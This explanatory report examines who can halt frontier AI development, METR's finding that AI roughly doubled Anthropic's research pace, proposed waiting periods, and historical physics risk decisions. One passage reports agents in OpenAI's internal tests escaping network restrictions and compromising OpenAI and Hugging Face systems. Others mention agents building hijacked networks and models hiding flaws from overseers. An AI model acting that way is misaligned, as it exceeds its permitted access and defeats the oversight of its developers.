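# Whether AI companies should continue research that experts warn could be catastrophic, and who decides

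## What is being decided, and who could decide it

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. People at both companies have said that much more capable systems could escape human control and cause mass death or irreversible harm to society. On 30 November 2026, both companies published essays about the pace of this work. Anthropic had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders asked for limits on how far AI may surpass people, but neither company stopped building. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was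 imperative to go on building smarter AI. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") noted that both companies had kept releasing frontier models through the autumn. Both described their aim as moderating the pace.

The questions are whether a company should continue work that its own experts think might end in catastrophe, and who should make that decision. AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the odds, so whoever decides will have to do so without an agreed figure. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, from the end of 2023, collected estimates that hardly overlap. Two self-described AI optimists put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20%, and the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a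 powerful AI built with the techniques of the time would almost certainly kill everyone. The median researcher in a survey gave 5 to 10%.

Amodei gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build the technology safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if rivals are the real obstacle, Amodei should say that an indefinite pause would be desirable provided every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would oppose even that pause, he should say so and rest his case on the other two reasons. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise leaves the judgement with Anthropic, and Mowshowitz finds no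 explanation of how the company would notice that it could not build AI safely.

### Where a company can stop

"Continuing" covers at least four decisions.

1. Choosing a research line, which is a continuing programme of work towards one capability. A company that stops here does not pursue the capability at all.
2. Starting a training run. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.
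3. Using the model inside the company, or internal deployment. Staff may use a new model to write software, run experiments or help build the next model, before or without any public release.
4. Releasing the model to customers or to the public.

A company can hold back at one of these points and continue at another, so when it says it has paused, it matters which of the four it means. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November covered three of them, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*: the company delayed training, limited internal use of one model while testing continued, and postponed the general release of some advanced models. Smaller research projects continued, as did the research line itself, the effort to build ever more capable models.

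Much of the public argument has been about releasing AI models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his June 2026 proposal for a system based on aircraft inspection. Qualified outsiders would test an AI model before its release, and a government agency could block it or pull it from the market. This approach makes sense when the harm depends on a customer using the model. For example, most criminals who want a model's help with a cyberattack can't get access until the company sells it.

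Other dangers arise before release, when even a strict rule on release does not apply. A spy can steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, as soon as training has produced them. A model in reinforcement learning or under test may already be running programs and using networks, and it may go beyond what its developers allowed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July.

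A company can also use a new model internally to work on its successor. This is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors (the process is "full" when no human takes part). The company could repeat the step several times without releasing a model. A regulator who examines models only at release would not see these internal models, which might be well ahead of the released ones.

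By November Amodei had extended his proposal to earlier stages of development. Companies would assess the risks before they began training or internal deployment, and regulators could block either of these as well as a commercial release, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Before a training run there is no model to test, so whoever decides must judge from the previous model, forecasts of the next one and the state of the company's security. Business Standard points out that no common method exists even for deciding whether a finished model can safely help to train its successor. Stopping earlier prevents more harm but relies on less evidence than stopping later, which is a reason to have checks at several points. A decider with power only over release cannot block training or internal deployment.

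### Who has what power

At least nine kinds of people or bodies could make these decisions: a research lead, the chief executive, the board or its safety committee, the shareholders, other companies, outside evaluators, courts, legislatures and the public. Their powers at the end of 2026 differ greatly.

A research lead can drop an experiment or argue against a whole line of work, but the company's management grants that power and can overrule the lead or give the work to someone else. The chief executive can halt work at all four points and set the test for resuming it. Amodei, for example, wrote that Anthropic would extend its training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", where "we" means the company.

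A board of directors can replace a company's chief executive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes an unusual arrangement. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains; it would have to change the board and leave the decision to the new directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes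 from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Formally, people above the chief executive could order a halt, but a duty to balance three interests does not set a level of risk at which they must do so.

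Shareholders have less power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the seven founders hold, through a company of their own, a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while all the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says public shareholders will have no voice in how the company runs. They do have votes, but the founders can outvote them on any general matter, whether investors want the company to move faster or slow down.

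Rivals can set an example for a company but cannot give it orders. Amodei thinks example has a strong influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Altman and Brockman, however, say that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep to comparable standards. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing to mean that it would admit outside evaluators without waiting for others but slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. Rivals' behaviour evidently influences the decision but does not determine it.

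Outside evaluators can examine what a company agrees to show them and advise the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading AI company that had said who outside the company could stop its work.

Courts can order a company to stop, but only if someone with a legal claim asks them to. Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to try to halt AI development, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

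Legislatures could give a regulator power over all four decisions, but so far they have mostly required information and precautions. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce risks, test their models, report serious incidents and maintain security. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Business Standard, none of the three laws limits how quickly models may improve themselves. The lack of such limits is partly a choice. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could, in practice, require American companies to slow frontier development today, with little setup time, beginning with a temporary pause that also covers models in internal use.

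The public can vote, protest or refuse to buy, but none of these directly decides whether a particular training run goes ahead. Altman and Brockman nonetheless write that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", without describing how society would answer it. Their proposal relies on standards that the companies agree among themselves, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, and it includes no specific role for governments, no named verifier and no stated consequence for a company that breaks the standards. Amodei wants the law to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic agree that shared limits would be useful but disagree about who should have the power to enforce them.

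### Accountability and the power to stop

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence for it, such as dismissal, a fine, a court order or an instruction to repair the damage. If nobody can impose a consequence, the decider may still explain the decision fully and honestly, but can ignore any response.

Transparency is the publication of information. Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers were not responsible, and that it could not assure them its own efforts to reduce those risks would succeed. This disclosure gave investors important information but no say in the next training run. Advice is an opinion that the decider remains free to reject, so even early, correct advice from experts may change nothing.

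Stop authority is the power to halt a project, as distinct from the power to advise, warn or publish. It differs from accountability mainly in timing, since hearings and lawsuits usually come after the decision. That delay is tolerable when someone can repair the harm or compensate for it, but an irreversible catastrophe may leave nobody to hold a hearing. For risks of that size, the power to intervene beforehand matters most, and accountability helps chiefly by making the people who hold that power afraid to neglect it.

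A dispute among astronomers shows what happens when both are missing. Around 2005, some of the people who search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations became enthusiastic about sending messages too. Others feared that a message might attract a hostile civilisation. Supporters answered that such a civilisation could probably detect Earth's ordinary radio signals anyway. AI Impacts reports that in 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, the field's closest equivalent to a regulator, drafted a principle that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send messages. The academy never adopted it. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. The community reached no agreement, and in 2017 a group transmitted another message.

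Although the warning was public, the senders did not have to answer it before transmitting, and no institution could have penalized them afterwards. The signatories may well have been wrong about the danger, but the senders did not have to show that.

Five questions bring out the same features in any case of this kind, whether the work is physics, biology or AI.

1. Who warned, and on what evidence? A calculation, an accident in a laboratory and a survey of opinion support a warning in different ways. It also matters whether the person who warned had seen the work from inside, and whether that person had something to gain or lose.
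2. Who decided? The answer should be a person or a body, and it should say which of the four decisions they took. "The company" often hides a disagreement within it.
3. By what standard? The decider may have written down a limit beforehand or simply judged at the time that the risk was worth taking. For AI, AI Impacts found few attempts to state a limit at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered one: he might accept a risk of extinction as high as 2% if humanity would learn the answers to all its greatest questions. Across the present population that amounts to about 160 million expected deaths.
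4. Who could overrule the decision? A power that exists in a charter or a statute counts for more if somebody has used it, or at least tested it.
5. What happened next, to the work and to the people who had warned? A good outcome is weak evidence of a good decision, since a reckless gamble usually comes off when the odds of disaster are one in ten.

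## AI systems that do AI research: the work now in dispute

Amodei particularly wants the law to slow research that uses AI to build better AI. Anthropic and OpenAI already use their models for much of the programming and experimentation that goes into the next model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the dangers of AI models, studied the effect at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Experts disagree about whether this speedup will keep leading to further speedups, and about how worried people should be if it does.

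### How a model could bring forward its successor

A company finishes a model, and its researchers hand over much of their coding and experiment-running to it, so they can try more ideas in a month than before. Some of the ideas work, and the next model is ready sooner than it would otherwise have been. That model does a larger share of the work, and its successor arrives sooner still. This worries people because, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues, each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one.

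The process speeds up only if the tools improve faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each new model lets a company do the same research in two-thirds of the time. If every improvement takes the same amount of research and the first takes 120 days, the second takes 80, the third about 53, and so on. The endless series adds up to 360 days, so in theory an unlimited number of generations fits into a year. But if each improvement requires one and a half times as much research as the one before, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and every generation takes 120 days. These numbers are invented, and in practice shortages of chips or data would stop the first series long before its end. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" think the world is closer to the first case, while those who doubt one think it is closer to the second.

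Checking is harder to speed up. Testers have to find out how a model behaves over long tasks, security staff have to fix the vulnerabilities they find, and outsiders need time to read the evidence and argue about it. METR's study, for example, took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. At least one new model was therefore ready before the assessors had finished with its predecessors.

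A model that writes training code and grades the results could also pass a flaw to its successor, and if nobody found the flaw in the first model, the second might be better at hiding it. One response is that AI can speed up the checking too, and Amodei counts careful AI systems among the best defences against careless ones. AI checkers can help find bugs, but they are less useful for deciding whether to trust a model, because they may share its flaw.

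Companies now automate AI research only in part: people choose the goals and most of the experiments, and models do much of the labour. Full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, has not arrived. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Amodei thinks models may soon become capable of full recursive self-improvement, which he called "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

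The boundary between the two is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems. A person may approve every change and still understand fewer of them each month. Human participation could decline this way for a long time before anyone could say when it ended.

### What the companies and METR measured

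Anthropic's own index is the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index does not measure how much faster the research goes, and a company would save no time if its staff had to redo the model's work. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the projection with approval, but six months of growth from almost nothing is consistent with many different projections.

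OpenAI uses milestones instead. In September it announced that it had reached its "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The trade publication Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The next milestone, an automated AI researcher, has a target date of March 2028. OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI wrote both definitions and judged for itself whether it had met the first.

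METR had less stake in the result than Anthropic and better data than the public. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests so that models from different years can be compared. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering interviews and other internal evidence, METR judges the rate of progress to be "around twice" that of March 2024 to October 2025, though its staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

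Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and individual speed-ups are not the same as a company-wide speed-up. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to such a survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people generally have estimating their own speed-up.

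However, the twelvefold and twofold figures can both be roughly right. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job still takes 54% of its former time, a speed-up of 1.85 times. METR does not offer this explanation, but the arithmetic shows why the slow parts of research matter so much. If models learned to do enough of those parts that 90% of the work went 12 times as fast, the company would move nearly six times as fast.

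METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a single research breakthrough might have started it in late 2025, but 80,000 Hours reports that these could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old pace. The 80% estimate is the least secure of METR's main numbers, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

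The index covers tasks that a tester can specify and mark, so it may exaggerate progress on work that is vaguer or harder to judge. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, which would make any later rate look fast. METR warned that it could instead be underestimating the trend if automating more tasks pushes the rate up again. It found no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in its conclusion.

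Outsiders who look only at released models can still argue that little has changed except for one jump in the spring. Mowshowitz concedes that this reading was valid until METR added the internal models to the chart. The apparent pace also depends on the index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's original. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks that a model does by itself, while Epoch's depends mainly on difficult mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's because a feedback loop requires coding. But an index weighted toward coding may be a poor measure of how quickly AI is improving at everything else.

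### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, already defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches this point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

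In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and in September it said it had seen no sustained twofold acceleration. In the first week of November, METR put the speed-up at "about twice". Most of the difference between the figures comes from which models they cover. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, and the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Even 1.9 is slightly less than two, and its confidence interval includes values above and below two. Anthropic could also argue that METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall progress, and that a year or less of fast growth is too short to call sustained.

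Two things count against that defence. First, under the policy it is enough to expect to reach two, and a company that sees 1.5, then 1.7, and has better models in training may reasonably expect that. Second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the earlier evidence, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. It also found, as KSL reports, that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

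Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study and had not seen the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis of where the company stood. The September statement was therefore defensible on the central estimates for released models, but it was badly out of date within about six weeks. It also depended on how Anthropic interpreted "sustained" and "overall", terms it had written into the policy itself.

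### The warnings and the doubts

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because of the beginnings of recursive self-improvement and the summer's attacks, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies spent the time on alignment.

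On 28 September, 22 researchers published a paper about the pace of AI development. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Earlier that month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill all humans. Evan Hubinger, who still works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%. After METR's report, Cotra calculated that what she called a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, a result that depends mostly on the assumption that the acceleration compounds.

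The typical expert expects much slower progress. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming that it did arrive, the median date was 2050. The definition was demanding, since the system had to beat a very good professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical. A model could transform AI research and still fail that test in law or accountancy. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The forecasts also cover only timing, so they don't show how dangerous the experts think the technology would be.

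Of the named sceptics, the technologist Ramez Naam raises the objection most relevant to the loop. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If better models do not get better at laboratory work, the loop cannot sustain itself. METR's finding answers part of this objection, since it drew on internal models that outsiders could not see. But METR studied Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and tests that a marker can score are where one would expect scores to differ from performance in real research.

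Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the loop may produce ever better programmers and still stall. That would be limited reassurance, because a system doesn't need a human-like mind to break into a computer network. In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's latest model was artificial general intelligence. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle anything about the speed of research at Anthropic, which METR estimates doubled with models that need not count as general intelligence.

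Forecasters on the worried side have also been wrong, but they underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their worry is more believable than it would be if they had found what they predicted.

### What an expert warning is evidence for

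Some expert warnings ask for trust, while others give an argument that can be checked step by step, whoever makes it. The case for a feedback loop is an argument, and measurements now support some of its steps but not others. Models do more of the research, and progress at one company has sped up, but nobody has observed several generations in a row each shorten the time to the next. Fast improvement also doesn't imply that people will lose control. That claim needs a further argument about whether alignment and security can improve at the same speed, which METR's figure of 1.9 does not measure.

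Outsiders have to take Hubinger's figure on trust, because "above 10%" by itself contains no mechanism they can check, and there is no record of similar events to test his forecasting against. It still shows that someone who knows the systems and works on making them safe is far from sure that the work will succeed. Amodei objects to treating such numbers as the odds on a set of dice, because the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He has a point, but a well-informed insider's estimate already includes a guess about how carefully his company and its rivals will behave.

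Counting experts is misleading when they have all read the same document. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Infobae and 80,000 Hours all carry the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, and all took it from METR, which got its data from Anthropic. Cotra thanks Greenblatt and several other well-known forecasters for their help with her essay. They are capable people who may well be right, but they talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations. The 22 signatures on the September paper should likewise count for less than 22 independent findings, because they show only that the authors accept the same argument.

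Employees had said for months that what they saw inside the companies was alarming, but outsiders could not tell whether they had good grounds for saying so. METR's study provided an outside check. After METR's staff saw the internal data, most of those on the project came to believe in an acceleration that they had not expected. The public still has to take this partly on faith, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But two organisations now vouch for the acceleration, and one of them, METR, earns nothing from Anthropic's sales. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

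The people giving these warnings also have interests of their own. The broadcaster NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested. Giving up money is good evidence of his sincerity but no evidence that he was right. Employees who stay usually own shares whose value depends on the work continuing, so warning about the work goes against their financial interest, while concluding that the company should carry on anyway serves it. Sceptics have financial interests too. LeCun has founded a company that pursues a different approach to AI and stands to gain if investors lose faith in language models.

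The most common charge against the companies is that the warnings are marketing. A company that says its product may soon design its own successor is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and that Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion, while their leaders called for a slower pace. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their issue price the week before Amodei's November essay, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the day he published it. That rise doesn't establish his motives, but it gives no sign that the warning hurt the company.

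Marketing alone does not seem to explain Anthropic's reports of faster AI development. In August it published a report that METR judged to understate the acceleration. It then removed evidence from METR's study that would have made the speed-up more convincing. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said it was removed because it was commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. A company that only wanted to impress people would have set those concerns aside and published the largest speed-up it could defend before the share sale.

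A less flattering explanation also fits the facts. Anthropic stood to gain from a low figure, since crossing its own threshold would commit it to costly precautions. It therefore had reasons to favor both high and low figures, so the charge of "marketing" is little help in predicting what it would say. The charge is stronger as an objection to the proposed rules than as a reason to doubt the danger. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that if rules are aimed at companies with armies of lawyers, the incumbents will write them and shut everyone else out. He could be right even if every warning about recursive self-improvement is sincere and correct.

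### The waiting period

Amodei wants to slow the loop with a delay between finishing a model and using it to build the next, which would give people time to study the model before it influenced its successor. Since November, whenever Anthropic has finished a model that advances the frontier, it has waited 14 days before using it for research on later models, except for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under the proposed law, the delay would apply to a much more capable model, safety work would again be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

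The table uses the invented numbers from earlier to show how a delay would affect the number of successors a company finishes within 365 days. The company finishes a model on day 0, and once it may use that model, the successor takes 120 days of work. At a steady pace, every later successor also takes 120 days. At an accelerating pace, each new model cuts the time by a third. In the first two columns of results, all work on the next frontier model stops during the delay. In the last column, the company continues the work with the older model, which works at two-thirds of the speed of the new one.

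| Waiting period | Steady pace, work stops | Accelerating pace, work stops | Accelerating pace, older model carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | no limit on paper | no limit on paper |
| 14 days | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 60 days | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 90 days | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The wait slows progress modestly when development moves at a steady pace. It matters far more during runaway progress, because no generation can take less time than the wait. If development took no time and all work stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would still limit a company to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to four. This supports Amodei's claim that even a short delay is useful.

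The last column gives less support to a long wait. If the older model keeps working, the third successor arrives on about day 313 with a 60-day wait and about day 340 with a 90-day wait, so adding a month to each step delays it by less than four weeks in total. A stricter rule would have to restrict the older models too, which would be close to the pause that Amodei rejects.

Real generations may already be shorter than 120 days. If each of Anthropic's three recent internal models counted as a new frontier model, the 14-day rule would have let the July model join the work by mid-August. A 60-day rule would have delayed it until about September, when its successor may already have finished training.

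People who think the proposal goes too far worry about rivals and the regulator. Freedom Bunker observes that Google has released four frontier models since the middle of October and shows no sign of waiting. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Two 90-day waits would use up six months, the lower end of that lead, if all frontier work stopped, but the actual loss would be smaller because work would continue with older models. A legal rule for all American companies would at least keep any of them from being disadvantaged against the others, though it would not address competition from China. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave as intended but never asks how to ensure the same of the regulators who could shut it down.

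More cautious critics complain that Anthropic's wait is too short. It is less than a quarter of the shortest period that its own chief executive recommends. The Straits Times attributes the gap to the need to balance safety against investors' wish for new models. The effect of the wait also depends on which model triggers it. A company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none of them was a large enough advance. It could also describe research as safety work even when the results helped make models more capable. Mowshowitz fears that companies could game the risk reports Amodei wants the law to require, and they could game a waiting period in the same way if they classify their own models.

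A wait also doesn't ensure that anyone will understand the model by the time it ends. Anthropic did use its six-week training delay to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But METR needed 78 days to reach uncertain conclusions about one company, so an outside study on that scale would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Under the proposed law, an agency could ask for more time if the evidence was still unclear. At Anthropic, only the company can extend the wait, and Amodei presents its voluntary measures as experiments, without promising to keep them.

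## Physicists who calculated whether they would destroy the Earth

Before the first atomic bomb test and before the start of two large particle colliders, physicists asked whether the experiment could end life on Earth. Their question was narrower than METR's, and they had well-tested theories to answer it with. Each time, they concluded that the experiment was safe and went ahead, and their physics has held up so far. People still disagree about how small such a risk must be, who should set the limit, and how much to trust a calculation of safety.

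### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, worried for a time that the bomb's heat might start a nuclear reaction in the air. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but light nuclei, such as those of the nitrogen that makes up most of the air, can release energy by fusing. Because they repel one another, they fuse only when they are hot enough to collide at great speed. If the bomb made nearby nitrogen nuclei fuse, and their energy heated the next layer of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the planet.

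A fusion reaction in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, mainly through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it, and most of this radiation escapes without heating the next layer because air is transparent to it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the gains and losses in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory in August 1946. Where they did not know a value, they chose one that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they touched. Even so, they found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", according to the summary reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrowed at very high temperatures, but the bombs then under consideration were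 far too weak to heat enough air that much.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent considers this a fairly definitive refutation, but he notes that the three physicists allowed for a remote possibility that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They wrote the report 13 months after the first test explosion, so it may not match the calculations that their colleagues relied on at the time of the test.

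Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, made the only known attempt to set a limit. According to an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he said he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued. AI Impacts multiplies Compton's limit by the 2.3 billion people then alive and gets about 7,000 expected deaths.

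Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that anyone had calculated such a chance. He wrote in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent also finds nothing in the 1946 report that anyone could use to derive a probability. But Compton lived for three years after the interview appeared and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it. Kent infers that Compton probably gave the figure and thought a risk of that size was about the most he could accept.

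Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", according to Inside Science. Taken literally, this rules out any risk, so he seems to have treated three in a million as close enough to none. Nobody asked the public, so we don't know whether most people would have agreed. The project was secret, and AI Impacts concludes that a small number of scientists and officials probably assessed the risk and decided what to do about it. The question did reach Washington in a document, and one of the scientists later complained that officials kept sending the question back to them.

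Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who had no expertise in nuclear reactions, raised a similar worry in March 1946, before the navy's first underwater test. He wrote to Bethe that even the best minds lack the imagination to foresee what may happen far into new territory. He was less afraid of the sea burning than of the public turning against science if it learned how weak the argument for safety had been. Later work supported Bethe. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans would need about 20 times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, for even a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite them.

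### The collider on Long Island

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. Wilczek raised another possibility, a hypothetical particle called a strangelet, but said a disaster was "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), his comments set off a surge of media inquiries.

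Brookhaven's director then appointed four physicists to review the dangers: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason for delay. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote a separate review the same month, which was also favourable. CERN competed with Brookhaven and could have benefited from a delay there, which makes its physicists' verdict more credible. But CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions at much higher energies, so a finding of danger would have threatened its programme too.

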